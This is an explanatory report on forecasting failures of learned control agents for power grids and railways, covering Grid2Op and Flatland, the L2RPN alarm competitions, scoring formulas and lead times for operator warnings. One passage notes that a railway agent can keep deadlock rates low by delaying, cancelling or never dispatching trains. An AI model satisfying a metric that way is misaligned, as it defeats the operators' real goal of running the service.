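# Predicting failures of AI agents in power-grid and railway operation so that human operators are warned in advance

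## How learned agents are used in grid control and railway traffic management

People run electricity grids and railways from control rooms around the clock. Researchers have trained computer programs, called agents, to do part of this work, such as steering current away from an overloaded power line or deciding which of two late trains goes first. An agent chooses control actions step by step, usually after training by trial and error in a simulator. The operator is the person in the control room who is responsible for the grid or the traffic. Agents handle most situations well but some badly. Failure prediction aims to detect, while an agent still has control, that it will soon lose it, so that the operator can step in first. Nearly all published work on this problem uses simulated power grids, and there is much less evidence for railways.

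### Overloaded lines and what operators do about them

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the substations where local distribution begins. Its operators must keep the current on each piece of equipment below a thermal limit, keep voltage within a range, and match generation to consumption at every moment. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains these requirements for newcomers. Grid agents deal almost entirely with the thermal limit.

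The limit exists because current heats metal, and the heat grows with the square of the current. A line carrying 20% more than its limit therefore produces 44% more heat. The heat makes the metal expand and the line sag, and if it sags far enough, the current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. A short overload does little harm and leaves time to look for a remedy. If the overload lasts, the line has to be disconnected (it "trips"), because losing the line is better than letting it hang close to the ground.

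Tripping protects a line but can endanger the rest of the grid. The same power still flows from generators to consumers, and it spreads over the remaining lines according to their resistance. This may push another line over its limit, causing it to trip too and shift still more power onto the rest. Such a cascade can end in a blackout. Researchers track the danger using line loading, written ρ (rho), which is the current on a line divided by its thermal limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

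Operators cannot wait for ρ to reach 1, because they follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even after the loss of any single component. An unplanned loss of this kind is called a contingency. For example, suppose two identical lines run in parallel, each with a loading of 0.6. Neither is overloaded, but if one failed, the other's loading would rise to 1.2, so the operator has to act before either fails.

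The cheapest remedies are topology actions, which change how lines connect. An operator can switch a line in or out, or split a substation. Lines, generators and consumers attach to metal bars in the substation called busbars, which form a single node of the network while they are coupled. If the operator opens the coupling and divides the connections between two busbars, the substation becomes two nodes and the power takes different routes. Redispatch, which means telling some power stations to produce more and others less, works more directly but costs money. Curtailment cuts the output of wind or solar plants, which wastes free energy, and operators disconnect consumers only as a last resort.

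Despite those prices, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes operators' use of topology actions as minimal. The difficulty is that a grid has so many possible configurations. For a test grid of 118 substations, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the theoretical upper bound at 2^532. No control room can simulate more than a tiny fraction of these, so operators rely on switching actions they know from experience. Learned agents are attractive mainly because they might find good actions that nobody has thought to try.

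### Delays and what traffic controllers do about them

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how work is divided at DB InfraGO, the company that manages Germany's rail infrastructure. Signal setters handle the safety-related operation of a compact area, while dispatchers watch longer corridors and coordinate the signal setters, usually by telephone. When a train runs late, it may need the same section of track at the same time as another train. The dispatcher must then resolve the conflict by changing the order of the trains, sending one over a different track or to a different platform, adjusting speeds, or holding a train until another has passed.

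When dispatchers reschedule a train, they shift some delay onto others. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) reports that delays spread quickly where the timetable has little slack, and that the German network carries more than 40,000 train journeys a day. Rescheduling all affected trains at once is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case. Dispatchers mostly rely on experience or schemes prepared in advance.

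A mishandled overload on the power grid can black out a region within minutes. Mishandling a conflict between trains mainly causes delays, because the signalling system still carries out its own safety checks, but enough bad decisions can leave trains blocking one another with no way forward.

### Reinforcement learning and the two simulators

Most agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning. At each step *t* the agent receives a description of the situation, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward *r*. Training adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

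E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The policy in recent agents is usually a neural network. It is trained in simulation because operators cannot let an untrained agent experiment on a live grid. The network learns from the situations that come up in training, and nothing guarantees that it will behave sensibly in others.

The standard simulator for power grids is Grid2Op, which the French grid operator RTE developed and publishes as open-source software. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the agents that researchers have built with it, many of them for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Time advances in five-minute steps, so a one-week scenario has 2,016 steps. At each step the agent receives the flow on every line, the output of every generator,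 the demand at every consumption point and the current topology. It may switch lines, split or rejoin substations, redispatch or curtail generators, and use any batteries on the grid. By default it may change only one substation and one line per step, and it must then wait a while before changing the same substation or line again.

If a line stays overloaded (ρ > 1) for too long, the simulator disconnects it, but the run can continue. The run ends early, in what the competitions call "game over", when a consumer or generator loses its connection to the grid. The simulator simplifies the task by handling voltage and the balance between generation and demand. Its basic setting also does not require N-1 security, although later competitions added an opponent that attacks lines. An agent that survives a basic scenario has therefore met a lower standard than the one operators work to.

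Flatland is the counterpart for railways, built by an open research community with Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and Deutsche Bahn. Mussi and colleagues describe a map of square cells with tracks that allow only certain moves between cells. Each train is a separate agent that takes one action per step, essentially going on, turning at a switch, or stopping. Observations can cover the whole network or only a train's surroundings. Random malfunctions hold trains in place for several steps and disrupt the agents' plans. A run ends when all trains have reached their destinations or the allotted time runs out. Deadlocked trains stand still until the end of the run, without the sudden collapse seen in Grid2Op. Railway failure predictors try to foresee these deadlocks.

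### How a typical grid agent works

A typical grid agent does nothing most of the time. In the first competition, in 2019, one of the two winning teams added a warning flag that activated the agent only when a line came close to its limit, and van der Sar and colleagues report that every later competition solution uses such an activation threshold. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) sets it at a line loading of ρ = 0.98. Below the threshold, the agent leaves the grid alone or returns it step by step to its normal topology. Above it, the neural network proposes a few promising actions, the simulator computes how each would change the line loadings over a short forecast, and the agent takes the best one.

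In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) describe their program, which won the 2022 competition. It compares a topology action from a trained agent with a redispatch plan from an ordinary optimiser and applies whichever lowers the highest line loading more. If neither clears the overload, the program calculates a matching redispatch for each of the five best topology actions and applies a combination of the two. On the 118-substation grid, it achieved a survival rate of 82%, against 75% for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60%.

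The learned part of such programs can be small. The runner-up in 2022 searched topology actions by brute force, after its developers had tried reinforcement learning and found no improvement. The third-placed program contained no learning. The difference hardly matters to an operator, because a program that searches a fixed list of actions can run out of good ones, just as a neural network can.

Zetto and colleagues tested agents on a small grid of 14 substations, in scenarios of 8,064 steps, or four weeks. On average, the grid kept running for 10.5% of the steps when no action was taken, 1.1% with a basic learned agent, and 98.43% with their best agent. If failures fall on average halfway through a scenario, about one four-week run in thirty with the best agent ends in collapse, or one collapse every two to three years. No grid company would accept that rate from an unsupervised controller,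 and real grids are far larger.

The simulation check does not remove the problem either, because it relies on a forecast. Fuxjäger and colleagues drew up plans that used only topology actions, then tested them with wind output that differed from the forecast. Two tests raised or lowered all wind output by 10%, and two shifted it between east and west by 25% each way. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share increased the worst overload by an amount the researchers call potentially disastrous, and a few did so even when the forecast was right. Four hand-picked disturbances are not enough to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but they show that an agent can worsen congestion as well as fail to prevent it.

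### What has reached real control rooms

Published accounts up to late 2026 describe much software that recommends actions, but very little that carries them out and hardly any that is a trained reinforcement-learning agent. NESO, the British system operator, found tools for optimising grid topology partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States. It judged the technology to be at an early stage, with the solutions it examined still confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

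The best-documented case is GridOptions at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. But its developers, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describe it in *GridOptions Tool* as an optimisation program with no learned agent. It covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations and supports the security analysis that operators carry out the evening before. The program computes the line loadings for every topology in scope, with and without the loss of each component. It then narrows the results to about 20 to 30 plans that differ in how much they relieve the grid and how much switching they need, and the operator can choose one or reject them all.

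In TenneT's early experience, simple plans often lowered the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, though this figure does not come from a systematic count of congested days. The first deployed version gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans with occasional updates, because a full daily search took too long and would have left operators with an unfamiliar set of plans to understand each evening. TenneT has since had users rate the tool in a study. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) point out in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that information still flows only from the tool to the operator. From two sessions in the control room, they also report that forecasts become more certain as the moment of operation approaches, while the time to decide shrinks. Operators can compare scenarios a day ahead, but in real time they need one plan that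 works.

DB InfraGO, Germany's rail infrastructure manager, takes a similar approach with its dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB. From a snapshot of the traffic, the assistant has 60 seconds to find the routes, speeds and train orders that minimise delay at passenger stops, weighted by train priority. According to Zieger and Richta, the company rejected a purely learned model because its choices would be hard to explain or prove optimal, and an infrastructure manager has a duty not to favour one train company over another. Machine learning supports the optimiser by predicting speed profiles that shorten its search.

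ADA-PMB's optimiser computes how far its solution could be from the best possible one, and the program passes the result on only if that gap is at most 10%. This is relevant to failure prediction because the program can detect when it has not found a good enough solution. A policy network produces an action in every state, with no guarantee of how close that action is to the best one.

The assistant still only advises dispatchers. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* lists four corridor regions where it is in use, among them the Frankfurt area and the line from Munich to Lindau. Dispatchers have had to read its advice in a separate window and then telephone the signal setter, so good recommendations go unused when traffic is at its worst. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* gives December 2026 for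 integration into the dispatching screens, while Trackopedia gives the end of 2027.

DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, has tested reinforcement learning on a traffic simulation. In Switzerland, SBB's controllers use a system that shows traffic in real time and offers routing options. SBB expects to invite bids for a new generation of control technology from 2027 and to phase it in from the early 2030s, according to Railway PRO's *SBB is preparing a new generation of digital train control systems*.

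Much of the research on agents for these control rooms now takes place within AI4REALNET, a European project with a budget of about €4 million that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its participants include RTE, TenneT, SBB and Deutsche Bahn. The project develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, at levels ranging from full human control to full automation. According to Bessa in *AINETUS*, its open-source results include a component that predicts agent failures.

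### Recommending, acting and taking over

Some control-room software already acts on its own, but on a narrower task. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid (2026) uses a program called Optimizer to activate control energy, the reserve that keeps generation and consumption in balance. Optimizer began as a recommendation tool that operators hardly used, partly because using it took too much time, and the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into an autopilot that activates the energy itself, while operators check the results at regular intervals. Balancing is a different problem from relieving an overloaded line, so this case is weak evidence on whether topology agents are ready for the same step. It does show that a company may let software act on its own because its recommendations took up too much of operators' attention.

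What makes a warning useful depends on whether the agent acts or only recommends actions. In Grid2Op the agent acts alone, and the survival figures above are for grids with no human operator. When a tool only recommends, the operator is already involved, and the tool fails if it offers no plan or one that will not work. An early warning then saves the operator time waiting for a usable suggestion. When the agent acts, the operator may be busy with something else and must first work out what state the grid is in and what the agent has already changed, so the warning has to come earlier by at least the time this takes.

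Without warnings of failure, the operator of an imperfect agent must either check every action, which takes most of the effort the agent was meant to save, or trust the agent and discover the failure when lines start to trip. Mussi and colleagues therefore want AI systems that can detect and report situations outside their limits, an ability that the 2021 grid competition had already begun to score. An agent that fails to keep the grid running in one month out of thirty could be well worth having if the operator were warned in time, without too many false alarms in the other twenty-nine.

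## Defining the failure to be predicted and the warning time needed

Developers build a failure predictor from simulated runs in which they have marked the moments before a failure. To mark them, they must decide which event counts as the failure and how far ahead to predict it. They must also know how long the operator needs to respond, since a correct prediction is useless if it arrives too late.

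### What counts as a failure

The simplest definition for a power grid is loss of supply, which Grid2Op records automatically as "game over". This is an undisputed failure, but it comes at the very end of the chain of events, and Grid2Op records the same "game over" whether a village or a city loses supply. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a run also ends by default if the agent's combined curtailment and battery orders would require power stations to raise their output faster than they can. A developer who trains on every game over may therefore be mixing blackouts with impossible orders.

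An unresolved overload comes earlier, and to define it the developer has to choose how long a line may stay above its limit. By default, Grid2Op disconnects a line after two steps (10 minutes) of overload, or immediately if the current exceeds a higher threshold, such as twice the limit. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), an account of that year's grid competition, gives 15 minutes as an example. This definition matches what operators watch, but it also counts many events that do not harm consumers, because a grid can often keep running after losing a line.

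A third option is to say that the agent has failed when it finds no acceptable action. Developers can check this without waiting to see what happens to the grid. For example, the winning agent of 2021 searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. This definition suits a tool that only recommends actions, but it misses plans that look acceptable only because the forecast is wrong.

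The most demanding definition counts an action as a failure if it is clearly worse than what an operator would have done. An agent would fail by this definition if it curtailed a wind farm when a switching action would have been enough. However, it is difficult to know what the operator would have done. The French grid operator RTE records its dispatchers' actions, but *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018) notes that the records do not properly document the reasons for them, and that many of the actions anticipate later problems. Developers can instead compare the agent with an optimiser or a stronger agent, but the reference is then another program rather than a human operator.

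*Forecast RL Agent Failure*, ainetus' open-source predictor from the AI4REALNET project, uses different definitions of failure in its messages and its training labels. The messages warn that the agent will fail "to provide a recommendation that solves a problem". The labels come from simulating the loss of a line and checking whether the grid has reached a failure condition an hour later. A grid can survive that hour with an overload that the agent never cleared, in which case the agent has failed by the message's definition but the label records no failure.

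Failure in railway operation can also be defined in several ways. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner et al., 2026) defines a train as deadlocked if it cannot move for the rest of the run. Deadlock is the closest counterpart to a blackout, but it is a poor definition of failure on its own because an agent can avoid deadlocks by never letting trains depart. The paper's agent kept deadlock rates below 5%, partly by delaying or cancelling trains when traffic was heavy. The paper therefore uses the share of trains that arrive as its main objective and total delay as a secondary one.

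Passengers would probably rank delay higher. A delay limit detects ordinary bad days, when every train arrives but many are late, though someone has to choose the limit. The earliest sign of failure is an infeasible plan, meaning no valid path can get a train to its destination in the time left. Castagna and colleagues' program already checks for this before a train departs.

### Predictions with and without an assumed outage

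A failure prediction can be unconditional ("the agent will fail within 30 minutes") or conditional ("the agent will fail if line X trips"). Grid operators are used to conditional statements because, under the N-1 rule, they routinely simulate the grid with one component missing to check whether the outage would cause an overload. A conditional failure prediction also estimates whether the agent could clear that overload.

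The two forms are linked by the probability of each outage. If *s* is the present state and at most one line trips during the period, then

P(failure | s) = P(no outage) × P(failure | s, no outage) + Σ P(line i trips) × P(failure | s, line i trips).

In the 2021 competition, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day. The chance of an attack in any half hour was therefore about 2%, or roughly 0.2% for each line if all were equally likely. Suppose the agent can handle everything except the loss of one particular line. A perfect unconditional predictor would put the risk of failure in the next half hour at 0.2%, which is too low to justify a warning. With a perfect conditional predictor, the operator would learn that the agent has a 100% chance of failing if that line trips, and could act while the line is still in service.

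Sudden collapses are common in simulation. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected 39,635 runs in which the grid failed. The highest line loading one step before the end was 1.03 or less in a quarter of them, and 0.61 in one run. Their best prediction model misclassified the state 25 minutes before failure as surviving in 38% of cases. They attribute this to sudden changes, such as line attacks, which don't show in the grid's state beforehand.

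Marot and colleagues tested how much it helps to simulate outages in advance. They started with a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded, then added a simulation of losing each line that the opponent could attack. Over 24 month-long scenarios, the number of successful alarms rose from 14 to 21 for an agent that did nothing, but only from 10 to 13 for one that searched for remedies. The second agent probably gained less because the simulation showed the overload after an outage but not whether the agent would fix it.

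The 2023 competition used the conditional form. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, explains that agents had to raise an alert when they might not cope with a contingency in the next hour. In RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, the event to predict is a game over within 12 steps of an attack, and the alert must come before the attack. A game over with no attack in the previous 12 steps scores zero, so the reward does not test whether an agent can warn that it is slowly losing control as evening demand rises. Operators therefore need unconditional predictions as well.

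### Failing agents and hopeless situations

Some grids would collapse whatever the agent did. To find out whether the agent is at fault, developers can restart the simulation from the same state, with the same demand, weather and outages, and compare the agent's results with those of doing nothing and of the best known alternative.

If the agent fails but the grid would survive with no action, the agent is causing the failure, and the warning should recommend suspending it or ignoring its advice. If doing nothing also fails but another plan works, suspending the agent is not enough, so the operator has to take over and the warning should include the plan. If no plan works, the operator should go straight to emergency measures, such as disconnecting some consumers, rather than lose time on further study.

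Lehna and colleagues found that the agents had no way to prevent 4,057 of their failures, or about 10%. In these cases, the opponent cut the line between substations 21 and 22, the lines still feeding the area overloaded, and the grid collapsed in less than three steps. Only reducing demand would have helped, and the agents could not do that. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error and suggest that future versions may need to permit load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some consumers. A real operator can shed load, so a warning may still be useful in these cases, but it would have to come before the line trips.

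Comparing an agent with doing nothing is informative if the comparison starts when the prediction is made and stops at the end of the period predicted. Lehna and colleagues ran each agent 16,620 times on one-week scenarios. The grid failed in 99% of runs when the agent did nothing, and in about 70% with either of two active agents. Because doing nothing almost always fails over a whole week, we learn little about a particular decision from a comparison of that length.

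A failed search also does not prove that a situation was hopeless, because the 2021 agents had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from at each step, and far more sequences of them. The two best agents each survived one scenario in which the other failed. This suggests that both scenarios could be survived, but the opponent did not necessarily attack the same lines in both agents' runs, so the agent that survived may have faced an easier week of attacks.

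### How much warning the operator needs

An operator who receives a warning must notice it, understand the problem, study the options and act, and the action must then take effect. The lead time has to cover all five:

lead time ≥ t(notice) + t(understand) + t(study) + t(act) + t(effect).

The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 shows how quickly a human response can use up the available time, although no learned agent was involved. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) dates the first fault, on a Swiss line, to 3:01 a.m. According to the final report by UCTE (2004), then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, a neighbouring line took over the load and could bear the overload for about 15 minutes. Swiss operators tried and failed to reconnect the first line manually at 3:08, then telephoned the Italian control centre at 3:11. Italy's reduction in imports took effect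 at 3:21, according to UCTE, but the overloaded line sagged into a tree and tripped at 3:25. Automatic protection then cut Italy off from its neighbours almost at once.

Ten minutes passed before the telephone call and the remedy took another 10, but the operators had only 15. Swissinfo reports that UCTE faulted the Swiss operators for not realising this limit. A warning five minutes earlier might have left enough time for the same remedy, but that remedy was too small, and finding a better one would have taken longer.

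For the 2021 competition, Marot and colleagues assumed that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes to study a problem and make an informed decision, and they treated alarms in the last 10 minutes as too late. These figures are design assumptions, not measurements of operators at work, but they are plausible. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* describes studies that use forecasts in five-minute steps over several hours and require many manual entries and simulations. Carrying out the decision also takes time. Under Grid2Op's default rule of one substation per five-minute step, a plan that changes four substations needs 15 minutes from the first change to the last.

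If an overloaded line trips after 10 or 15 minutes, a warning at the start of the overload leaves too little time for a 35-minute study. The predictor must either anticipate the overload or be paired with a plan prepared in advance. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that issues warnings with a lead time chosen by the user, and proves a limit on the rate of failures that occur without such a warning. The user still has to work out how much lead time the job requires.

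Comparable timings for railways are scarce. Castagna and colleagues write that dispatchers have little time to react, but give no minutes. DB InfraGO's assistant is allowed 60 seconds for its calculation, which doesn't include the time the dispatcher needs to read the result and telephone. The deadline depends on where the train is, because a dispatcher can divert it only before it reaches the last suitable switch. If a train is 10 km from that switch and travelling at 120 km/h, the calculation, reading and telephoning must all fit within five minutes.

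### One run, two sets of labels

The invented run below shows how much the labels depend on the definition of failure. The label is 1 if a failure occurs within the next 20 minutes and 0 otherwise. In one column, failure means loss of supply, and in the other it means a line trip, which happens when a line has been overloaded for three steps in a row. Labelling stops at the first failure, and the loadings are those just before any trip.

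| Time | Highest loading (ρ) | Event | Loss of supply | Unresolved overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 0.91 | | 0 | 1 |
| 18:05 | 0.97 | | 0 | 1 |
| 18:10 | 1.04 | Line A overloaded | 0 | 1 |
| 18:15 | 1.06 | | 0 | 1 |
| 18:20 | 1.08 | Line A trips | 0 | failure |
| 18:25 | 0.96 | Other lines take over its load | 1 | – |
| 18:30 | 0.99 | | 1 | – |
| 18:35 | 1.03 | Line B overloaded | 1 | – |
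| 18:40 | 1.09 | | 1 | – |
| 18:45 | 1.15 | Line B trips, a town loses supply | failure | – |

The two definitions have no positive labels in common. A predictor trained on loss of supply would learn to label 18:15 as safe, although line A is overloaded and about to trip. Its first correct warning would come at 18:25, when one line has already disconnected and only 20 minutes remain before the loss of supply, well short of the 35 minutes that Marot and colleagues allow for a study. Predicting 35 minutes ahead would move the first positive label to 18:10. If the agent had found a remedy at 18:35 and kept the town supplied, every loss-of-supply label would be 0, but the overload labels would not change.

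Lehna and colleagues defined failure as loss of supply and labelled the moments one, three and five steps before it, which in this example are 18:40, 18:30 and 18:20. They drew their examples of survival from heavily loaded moments at least six steps before a failure, so 18:15 could enter the training data as one of them.

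## Having the agent raise its own alarm

An agent that simulates its actions before taking them has some evidence about its own limits. If every simulated action leaves a line overloaded, it can warn the operator as well as apply the least bad option. The 2021 competition, "Learning to run a power network with trust", brought such warnings into grid control by scoring agents on them as well as on how they ran the grid. Marot (2022) explains in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that agents in earlier competitions had survived more and more scenarios but were still far from perfect, so operators would not trust them to run a grid alone. The organisers hoped that operators could trust an imperfect agent if it warned them when it was at risk of failing.

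### The attention budget and the alarm score

The competition attracted 100 participants. According to L2RPN's *Competitions*, it ran from 25 June to 24 September 2021, and the organisers kept the unseen scenarios for the last three days. These 24 scenarios each lasted a week and used about a third of the 118-substation test grid. The simulated opponent was more likely to disconnect heavily loaded lines, and it kept each line out of service for two to eight hours. At any step, the agent could raise an alarm and name which of three regions it expected trouble in.

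If the competition had only rewarded correct warnings, the best strategy would have been to raise an alarm at every step. The organisers therefore gave each agent an attention budget, *b*, to represent the limited attention of an operator:

b(t+1) = b(t) − 1, if the agent raises an alarm at step t

b(t+1) = min(3, b(t) + 1.5/288), if it does not

A day has 288 steps, so the agent regains 1.5 units a day and takes 16 hours to regain the one unit that an alarm uses. It cannot raise an alarm with less than one unit left. With a full budget, it can raise three alarms in a row, but must then wait 16 hours before raising another.

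Marot and colleagues scored the alarms separately for each scenario. If the grid survived the week, the agent received 100 points, however many alarms it had raised. If the grid failed without a valid alarm, the agent received −200 points. An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and was worth most at 35 minutes. Naming the wrong region cut an alarm's value by a third. If several alarms were valid, only the best one counted.

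The alarm score made up 30% of the total. The other 70% was an operating-cost score, which ran from −100 to 100 and included the cost of blackouts. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* has the same weights.

### Which formula the competition used

The preprint and the journal version of the paper both print a formula in which an alarm loses value in proportion to its distance from the ideal time. The timing factor is 1 − d/5, where *d* is that distance in five-minute steps. This formula does not reproduce the paper's results, but a squared version, 1 − (d/5)², does. The table below compares the two for alarms that earned only two thirds of the points because they did not name the right region.

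| Minutes before failure | d | Printed formula | Squared formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 1 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 2 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| 20 | 3 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 15 | 4 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |

The simulator's code, in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, also uses the squared version, so that version applies. It penalizes small timing errors less than the printed formula does. An alarm that is 10 minutes early keeps 84% of its value, compared with 60% under the printed formula.

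In the code, an alarm raised exactly 10 or 60 minutes before the failure, at the edge of the window, has a timing factor of zero. The agent then receives the full penalty, as if it had never raised the alarm, instead of zero points. With five-minute steps, an alarm therefore has to come between 15 and 55 minutes before the failure to earn anything. This public reward code also halves the value of an alarm for the wrong region, whereas the competition reduced it by a third.

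In one of the winning agent's runs, a December scenario, the grid collapsed at step 710. The agent had raised its best alarm nine steps, or 45 minutes, earlier. This was two steps from the ideal time, so the timing factor was 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84. The alarm did not name the right region, which reduced its score to 100 × 0.84 × 2/3 = 56. After weighting, it added 0.3 × 56 = 16.8 points to the total. Survival would have added 30 points, and failure without a valid alarm would have subtracted 60. If the agent's operating score for that week had been 20, its total would have been 30.8 with the alarm and −46 without it.

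### What the two best agents achieved

The winner, Xd_silly, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios and failed in eight, seven of which were the same. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four. The leaderboard in the preprint by Marot and colleagues shows how much this mattered:

| Agent | Total | Operating cost | Alarms |
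|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

Alarms account for about 6.2 points of the 9.8-point gap between first and second place. An agent that fails in 8 of 24 scenarios and never gives a valid alarm has an average alarm score of 0, so both agents gained a good deal from their warnings. The leaderboard figures do not quite match the scores listed for individual scenarios, which average 55.4 and 41.1. The paper does not explain the difference, but the two agents rank in the same order either way.

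The alarms were much better than chance at picking the time of a failure. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, and each could earn points only if the grid failed during a later 45-minute window. Randomly timed alarms at that rate would have caught about 2% of failures, while the winner caught 63%. There were only eight failures, but the gap is too large to be luck.

Most alarms were nevertheless not followed by a failure. The winner operated the grid for about 132 simulated days and the runner-up, which raised 0.78 alarms a day, for about 136, so they raised roughly 83 and 106 alarms. If only one alarm per failure counts as valid, about one in 17 of the winner's alarms correctly warned of a failure, and about one in 26 of the runner-up's. False alarms hardly affect the score, because the agent loses no points for them and they matter only if it later lacks the budget for another alarm.

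The agents showed no sign that they could locate the trouble. Only one of the nine valid alarms earned the full value for naming the right region, whereas picking one of the three regions at random should have been right about three times. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents were worse than random.

Seven failures came without a valid alarm. In six of them, the agent raised an alarm exactly 10 minutes before the collapse, which was too late to count. Marot and colleagues found that such failures often came right after an attack on one of the high-voltage lines. The agents reacted to the attack, but the grid collapsed too quickly for them to give enough warning.

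The seventh was a January scenario in which the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and then ran out of budget. After that, it made a long sequence of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal topology, and the grid collapsed. The winner got through the same evening with four actions. Its grid failed only 19 steps before the end of the week, and the winner had saved enough budget to raise a valid alarm 20 minutes ahead.

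Running out of alarm budget could also help an agent. In two scenarios, both agents raised their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the failure and had no budget left for another. They would probably have raised a later one if they could, so Marot and colleagues concluded that the good timing was partly luck.

### How the alarm modules worked

Both agents used a set of effective switching actions that the winner of the 2020 competition found. They differed in how far ahead they searched before raising an alarm.

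Xd_silly raised an alarm only when it found no sequence of up to four actions that relieved an overload. It sped up the search by using a neural network to estimate how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines, then running only the best candidates through the full simulator. It could not repeat an alarm within three steps. The search did not allow for uncertainty in demand, weather or attacks, so an agent of this kind can find a plan and raise no alarm even though the next attack will make the plan fail.

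SupremaciaChina chose one action at a time, without planning ahead. Its alarm rules checked whether any line was overloaded, whether any was out of service, and whether at least five steps had passed since the last alarm. A trained model also estimated how appropriate an alarm was at that moment, and the agent could raise one if the estimate exceeded 70%. In its validation runs, adding the model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points.

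The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, could not raise an alarm 10% of the time because it had less than one unit of its alarm budget left, compared with 1.5% of the time for Xd_silly. An overload alone was enough to trigger SupremaciaChina's rules, even when the agent was about to clear it. Xd_silly looked for a remedy first, so it raised fewer alarms about problems it could solve. This probably explains much of its advantage, though the two agents also differed in how well they controlled the grid.

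### Why alarms are harder to add to a better agent

In the tests by Marot and colleagues, both agents failed all 24 scenarios. The simple rule, which raises an alarm when one line is out and another is overloaded, gave valid alarms in 14 scenarios for the agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for the agent that searched for remedies.

The rule worked better with the passive agent because that agent did nothing to prevent a collapse after the warning sign appeared. If a line is out, another is overloaded and nobody acts, the grid will almost certainly fail. The searching agent often cleared the overload, so the same rule used up its budget on false alarms and left too little for the real failures. Suppose that 100 overloads occur, and that 80 of them lead to grid failure with the passive agent but only five with the searching agent. An alarm at every overload would be right 80% of the time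 for the passive agent and 5% for the searching one.

A capable agent also changes which failures occur. It prevents those that develop slowly and have an obvious remedy, which are the easiest to predict. The remaining failures are sudden collapses after an attack and situations in which several reasonable actions lead to a dead end.

Even after the researchers added simulated line losses to the rule, 11 of the searching agent's 24 failures had no valid alarm, compared with three for the passive agent. Marot and colleagues concluded that rules were not enough and that a learned alarm might do better. The runner-up gained a few points from its trained model, which is weak support for this, but nobody in the competition had trained a model on a large collection of the agent's own failures.

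### The 2023 competition: naming the dangerous outages

Sudden collapses were the main obstacle in 2021, because an agent cannot give 35 minutes' notice of a failure when the random attack that starts it comes only 10 minutes before. The 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, avoided this problem by having agents raise conditional alerts, one for each line that the opponent might attack. A presenter at ICEM (2023), an energy and meteorology conference, said the aim was to send alerts "when closer supervision is needed".

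The task was also larger. According to Artelys, the winning company, it used the full 118-substation grid, with 186 lines and a generation mix modelled on the one expected in France in 2035. Agents could act in three zones at once. They had 832 one-week scenarios for training, or almost 16 years of simulated operation.

The training reward that RTE published with the simulator gives these points after each attack, depending on whether the agent had an alert in place for the attacked line:

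| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in place | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

Completing the scenario earns another point. If two lines are attacked before a blackout and the agent raised an alert for only one, it receives the average of +2 and −10, which is −4. The final competition score used a separate function, so its values may differ from these.

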